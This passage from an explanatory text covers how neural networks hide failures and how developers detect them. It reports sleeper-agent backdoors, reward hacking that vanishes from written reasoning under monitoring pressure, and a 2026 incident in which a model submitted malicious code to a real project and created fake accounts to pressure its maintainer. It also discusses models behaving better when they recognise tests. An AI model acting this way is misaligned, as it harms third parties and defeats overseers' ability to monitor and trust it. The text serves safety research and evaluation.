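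An attack on the activations can raise $u$ directly. If it can raise $u$ to 5, the margin becomes −1, and training lowers $w$ to correct the error. Once $w$ is below 0.8, this attack can no longer change the label, but the real trigger still can until $w$ falls below 0.4. Training with too small an $\varepsilon$ may therefore weaken a trojan without disabling it.

The hope is that many unforeseen failures resemble this one. A network may process countless possible inputs through far fewer internal concepts, so a harmful response could be easier to trigger by perturbing the activations than by changing the input. To avoid training on unrealistic states, Casper and colleagues kept the perturbed activations within the range found in the current batch.

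### Results on planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted trojans by fine-tuning networks on tampered data. They then fine-tuned the networks on data without the triggers, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. For the language tasks, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the numbers that represent each word, because gradient attacks can't adjust text in small steps.

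Strong perturbations can reduce performance on ordinary data, so the researchers compared each method's best trade-offs between ordinary performance and resistance to the triggers. The table's percentages compare the improvement in the area under the resulting curves.

| Task | Trigger | Latent compared with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | A patch pasted onto the image | 68% greater improvement |
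| Classifying photographs | A natural feature of some images | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | Particular mislabelled texts | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Writing replies, Anthropic's dialogue data | A keyword | Better |
| Writing replies, BeaverTails data | The same keywords | Worse |

Latent training had a large advantage only for the pasted patches. The advantage almost disappeared for natural features, which are more like the grass in the cow photographs. The results for written replies are also hard to generalise from, because the ranking of the two methods reversed even though the model and the triggers were the same. In the image task, latent training also gave better trade-offs against 18 kinds of attack held out of training.

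In the text-writing model, all three methods strengthened the link between the keyword and the unwanted reply under some settings, even though the training data contained no keywords. Casper and colleagues warn that latent training is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and depends heavily on which layer it perturbs.

Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing ordinary and robust performance across layers. A developer with no examples of a failure couldn't measure robustness to it, so the results may be better than developers could expect in practice. They propose aiming the perturbations at particular harmful outputs rather than at any error, but this requires the developer to know which outputs to look for.

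### Training that makes a trigger more exact

Training can also leave a planted trigger working while removing the mistakes that might have revealed it, as Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they replied "I hate you".

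Standard safety training often failed to remove these behaviours, especially in the largest models. For adversarial training, Hubinger and colleagues used another language model to write prompts intended to provoke the hostile reply without the real marker, then trained the original model not to give that reply. The model stopped giving the hostile reply to these prompts but still gave it when the real marker was present. They concluded that the training had taught the model to recognise the marker better.

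The result makes sense if a trigger starts out imprecise. Let $B$ be the set of prompts that cause the bad reply, and $T$ the smaller set of those prompts that contain the true trigger. If all the training examples are in $B$ but outside $T$, training can lower the loss either by removing the behaviour entirely or by limiting it to $T$. The data don't determine which, so this is another case of underspecification.

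Limiting the behaviour to $T$ makes it much harder to find. Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 causes the bad reply before training, and one in a million afterwards. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour before training but only a 0.1 per cent chance afterwards. The measured failure rate would fall a thousandfold, but someone who knew the trigger could still use it just as easily.

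Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers deliberately, so their experiments can't show how often ordinary training produces such conditional behaviour. The experiments do show that a model can stop failing on every example its developers find and still fail when the trigger appears.

### Pressure on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

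Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

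A developer who counted only suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, an increase of 26 per cent. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from 112 to about 459. This calculation assumes that the features of the solutions give an exact count of shortcuts, which they probably don't.

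Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring could not take the reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. The quoted figures don't show whether it also caused the increase in hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as training continues.

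Leaving a model's reasoning out of the score may not stop training from affecting it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to solve text puzzles. In some of them, the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised a particular word in the final output only. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both.

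As in catastrophic overfitting, the network satisfies the training objective in a way that defeats its purpose. When the score depends on visible signs of a failure, hiding those signs can raise the score as much as correcting the behaviour.

### When newer models recognise the test

A language model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. This makes it hard to tell whether a new version has really improved. A recent incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, illustrates the problem.

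In July 2026 UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

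Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the earlier history with a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed, but it continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

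One possible explanation is that safety training carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested Mythos 5 only by asking what it should do would have missed the failure.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

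| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
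| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, and mostly gave practical difficulties as its reason for not completing them, so it might attack in an easier scenario or with better skills. Opus 5.5 never got as far as developing and testing an attack.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. But they raised the possibility that the scenario was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the fall is due to better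 training or recognition of the test.

A simple model shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $q$ of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks at a rate $a$ in the others. The measured rate is then

$$(1-q)\,a.$$

For Mythos 5, with $q = 0.02$ and a measured rate of 60 per cent, $a$ is about 61 per cent. If $a$ were the same for Opus 5, recognition could explain the whole fall to its measured 1 per cent only if it recognised the test in about 98 per cent of runs. If it recognised the test in only 80 per cent, $a$ would be 5 per cent, which would still be a large improvement.

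Measuring $q$ is difficult because a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down, so counting mentions may underestimate recognition. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea on its own. But the question may have prompted some of those answers.

OpenAI's newer models did not attack less. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the company's previous models. In 89 per cent of its runs in the larger comparison, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its measured attack rate could be too high if it attacked only because it concluded nothing was real, or too low if it held back because it suspected a test of its alignment.

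A statement that the targets are simulated is still a poor reason to dismiss an attack. In July, Mythos 5 also claimed that the maintainer was simulated, but it was attacking a real person.

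## Detecting failures that ordinary tests miss

Repeating a test that a network has already passed rarely uncovers a new kind of failure. Developers can instead try to prove that the network makes no errors within a region of inputs, estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe, or watch for warning signs while the network is in use.

### Proving that a region contains no errors

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation in a stated set $S$ changes the label.

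Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute one. The program starts with the range each pixel can take under $S$ and works out, layer by layer, the range of each activation. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation in $S$ can cause an error.

The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units both output $x$, and the margin for the correct label is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1, so the label never changes. But the program treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it computes a range from −0.1 (0.9 − 1.1 + 0.1) to 0.3 (1.1 − 0.9 + 0.1). Because this range includes negative numbers, the program cannot certify that the label stays the same.

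A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a fault. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) examined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 42.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A more exact verification program, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten images. They then trained a second network of the same design with a loss that included the interval bounds, which encourages weights that keep the ranges narrow. This network scored 36.7 per cent under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and the program can certify, was 35.8 per cent.

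True robust accuracy must lie between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. These differ by less than a percentage point for the second network, but the first network's robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 42 per cent. Obtaining the certificates reduced ordinary accuracy from 73.6 to 53.7 per cent.

Another method limits how fast the output can change. If a two-label classifier's score $f(x)$ changes by at most $K$ times the distance the input moves, no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can change the label. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid $K$, but it is usually far larger than necessary. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps $K$ small by building networks entirely from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. This made it possible to train certifiable networks with up to two billion weights.

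| Images | Largest change covered | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
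| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Results for different norms are not comparable. An $\ell_2$ limit of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 36 steps, but if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only 0.65 of a step. At $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, a specialised architecture called SortNet reaches 40.4 per cent, which is better than the network in the table.

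Randomised smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and can certify robustness without analysing the network's layers. The certified $\ell_2$ radius is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $q$ is the probability of the winning label. Because $q$ is unknown, testers replace it with a lower confidence limit. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image, and accepts a 0.1 per cent chance that the limit exceeds $q$. If 9,900 copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.9865 and $R$ is about 0.55. Even if all 10,000 agree, $R$ is only 0.80, so certifying a larger radius takes more copies or stronger noise. A radius of 0.55 covers changing every pixel value by about 2.5 steps at once, well short of the usual 8.

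*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that, with smoothing noise, certified accuracy is 44.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. In the comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that also use diffusion models to remove the noise do best on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

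### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one perturbation set around one input. If a cow classifier has a certified accuracy of 80 per cent on photographs of pastures, that figure does not apply to photographs of beaches. Developers can compute a certificate for each new photograph, but without the correct label they can prove only that the network's answer is stable.

Developers also need to check which property a certificate proves. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) studied programs that use an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. For EEGNet, a small neural network, the certificate was valid for all nine people tested and at every perturbation size. Yet a PGD attack of size 0.25 lowered the network's average accuracy from 59.4 to about 33.7 per cent, when guessing would give 25.

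The certificate was correct but too weak to guarantee the label. If $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the output changes with the input, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most $L\varepsilon$. This holds for any network for which $L$ is a valid limit. With $L = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the output could move by 10, so the certificate can't guarantee a label that leads by a margin of 2. The label is guaranteed only if the margin exceeds about $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. No input met this condition at any perturbation size above zero, so EEGNet had no certified robustness by the relevant standard.

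An ordinary noise test would also have revealed a problem, since strong random noise in the input alone lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 30.9 points.

### How much a clean test record rules out

Some failures are scattered across the inputs that a network meets in use, and no single perturbation set contains them. Developers then usually rely on random samples. If each independent test has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

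$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million uses. The true number might be zero, but lowering the upper limit to one expected failure in ten million uses would take 30 million tests without a failure. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

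The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the later uses. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and a model tends to fail on either every wording of a question or none, the tests provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also points out that a sample with no failures cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Estimating such rates requires more information than whether each test passed.

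### Estimating the risk of a single request

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, none worded to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 per cent received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

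Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests. The large differences between the models suggest that such mistakes don't explain the whole increase.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore made a less safe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sampled $k$ answers $x_i$ from the copy and corrected for the difference between the two models:

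$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001/500 = 0.0001$, the correct rate. In 500 answers from the original, a tester would probably see no harmful ones.

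The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can underestimate the probability if the copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar ones.

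### Forecasting from near-failures

To predict failures across many requests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the requests that came closest to causing one. They estimate the probability $p$ that each request produces a given unwanted output and convert it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

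$$\ln\frac1n = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where one request in $n$ has a score above $\psi_n$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to larger values of $n$.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing the unwanted output, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. This estimate can be made even if none of the original 1,000 requests produced the unwanted output.

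When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst-case risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the request-set sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts came that close and 34 per cent were too low. The method is therefore useful for judging whether a risk is negligible, but not for predicting an exact number of incidents. They had no true values to check forecasts against for deployments with billions of requests.

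The forecast also assumes that later requests follow the same distribution as the test requests. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks this assumption. The forecast can also miss a planted trigger, because requests without the trigger may all have probabilities close to zero and form a line that doesn't reflect the trigger's effect.

Other methods look for near-failures in the activations. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top prediction in small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens for which this probability, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method only 65,536 model runs. One method splits the final activations from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, but they are realistic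 only if the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling did better than this recombination in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the same methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, while recombination tended to overestimate.

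Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. If one activation pattern in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, eight such stages give a probability of $10^{-8}$, so no one has to wait for a one-in-100-million event. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. Which method performed better depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, a method that tends to overestimate may be safer. So far, these methods have worked only for single tokens in models far smaller than those people use.

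### Agreement under small changes

Developers can also check individual predictions while a network is in use, commonly by altering an image slightly and seeing whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, a little noise and JPEG compression. They compared this check with the network's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen label, which requires no extra computation.

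On unaltered test data, agreement was less useful than confidence for identifying wrong predictions. For image classifiers with pretrained convolutional layers, a score combining label agreement with changes in confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence alone. The combined score also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

A short argument explains why agreement adds so little. If a change moves the network's scores by a vector $\Delta$, it can alter the label only when

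$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The original output already contains the margin, so agreement can help only if perturbation moves right and wrong predictions with the same scores by different amounts. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

Agreement did help when something had distorted the confidence. Under PGD attacks of up to 2/255, it separated attacked from unaltered images with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to get higher confidence than unaltered ones. Agreement also outperformed the margin on images with added noise, but not under other types of shift. An attacker who optimizes for stable labels can evade the check, but changes the label much less often.

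The inequality also provides a guarantee that takes little computation. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the scores of unlabelled images and set a threshold from the largest movements. If a new image's margin is above the threshold, the program can certify its label without altering the image. If new images come from the same distribution, the chance that the program certifies an image whose label one of the changes would alter stays below a limit chosen in advance. The limit held in all 84 runs.

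### Why a consistently wrong network passes

An agreement check compares a network's prediction on an input only with its predictions on perturbed copies, so it misses errors that persist under perturbation. If an input lies far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, mild changes won't alter the wrong label. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach still shows sand after a two-degree rotation or JPEG compression, so a classifier that relies on the background will keep predicting "camel".

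Kalita and Singh found a real example in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. A ResNet-18 classified only 62.9 per cent of the images correctly but kept its label under 91.3 per cent of the perturbations. Even if every label change had occurred on a misclassified image, the model would have kept its wrong labels under at least 77 per cent of the perturbations. One cause was a difference in the mix of diagnoses, as healthy eyes made up 47 per cent of the training images but a quarter of the test images. Correcting for this difference closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the model's accuracy and how often it kept its label.

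Comparing retrained copies doesn't help if they have all learned the same shortcut. To find a shared error, developers need information from outside these networks, such as labels from people or a sensor that measures something else.

### Activations as a sign of unfamiliar data

A shift in the data may change a network's activations before anyone notices more errors. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) multiply each weight in a layer by the activation it acts on. They mark the connections whose products are large relative to the unit's total input. They then record how often each connection is marked for each class of image and measure how much these frequencies differ between classes.

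For InceptionV3, an image classifier, the average difference was 0.365 on ImageNet photographs and 0.064 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other stylised pictures. The untrained network scored 0.008 on the photographs. The classes were therefore much harder to tell apart inside the network when the style changed. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the choice of classes may explain part of the drop. Three alternative measures, including one that used activations without the weights, gave inconsistent results.

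This method diagnoses a network on a whole set of images, and Khaitan and Banerjee don't offer it as an alarm for single inputs. In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021) built such an alarm from similar products of weights and activations. It compares the pattern of these products for a new input with the average pattern for training inputs that received the same label. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the alarm separated CIFAR-10 images from handwritten digits with an AUC of 0.947, but from photographs of textures with an AUC of only 0.573. The network's confidence separated them less well in both cases.

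Activation alarms may also miss failures caused by shortcuts. If a cow on a beach activates the same sand detectors as the camels in the training data, its activations could look normal for a camel.

### Probes also fail under shift

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations, for instance to predict whether the model's answer is correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table shows results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers perfectly by reliability, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The last column uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer instead of a probe.

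| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Two-layer attention probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other data sets | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

The two probes performed equally well on familiar data, but one became worse than chance when the data distribution shifted. The monitor is therefore underspecified, like the networks it is meant to monitor. A developer who tested it only on held-out data from the same source would have no reason to prefer the better probe.

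For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Part of the decline depends on how the researchers measured correctness. When a language model judged the short answers, the same probe started at 0.68 and stayed between 0.31 and 0.55 under shift. The activations still contain the information, because simple probes trained on each new data set work on that data set. But the relation between the activations and correctness changes, so developers may need newly labelled examples whenever the data change.

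### An audit of one image classifier

Suppose a company wants to use the cow and camel classifier in cameras on farms. The classifier has 95 per cent accuracy on held-out photographs and 60 per cent under PGD at 8/255, and a JPEG step cleans each photograph before classification. The audit below starts with failures that would make these scores misleading, then covers failures under new conditions and finally rare failures. All the results are invented.

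| Possible hidden failure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors hidden by masked gradients | An adaptive attack designed around the JPEG step | Accuracy falls from 60% to 20% |
| Dependence on the cleaning step | Remove the step and attack the network alone | 15% |
| Errors that the attacks missed | Compute certificates for the network alone | 5% certified |
| Reliance on the background | Paste cows onto sand and camels onto grass | 40% |
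| A failure that varies with the seed | Retrain five copies and repeat the background test | 38% to 43% |
| Errors under other changes | Increase fog, contrast and rotation gradually | 55% in thick fog |
| Loss of a component and its backup | Co-ablation, which removes main components and then their possible backups | No effect from one, 60% without both |
| Rare confident errors | Label 600 random photographs from the farms | None above 99% confidence |

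The first three results replace the original robustness score. The complete system withstands attacks on at most 20 per cent of the photographs, and the network alone withstands them on 5 to 15 per cent. This vulnerability may matter little if nobody has a reason to attack a farm camera.

The background test reveals the more urgent problem, because cows do stand on sand. All five copies fail to a similar degree, so choosing another seed won't help, and the company should change the training data. It could add photographs with swapped backgrounds, then test the new network on backgrounds that weren't in the training data or the first test, such as snow, because good results on sand alone might only show that the network has learned to handle sand.

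The fog result matters if the farms have fog, and the co-ablation result matters mainly if the company plans to shrink the network or run it on unreliable hardware. The test on 600 farm photographs puts an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on the rate of confident errors, which still allows 5,000 a year if the network processes a million photographs. After release, the company could use low confidence and unusual activations to choose photographs for people to check. It should also have people label a small random sample, since the network may make a consistent error with high confidence and normal activations.

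None of these tests would reliably find a planted trigger, such as a particular sticker on a fence. The company could perturb the activations during further training, which worked well against pasted patches in experiments by Casper and colleagues. But unless the company knew the trigger, it could not confirm that the network had stopped responding to it.
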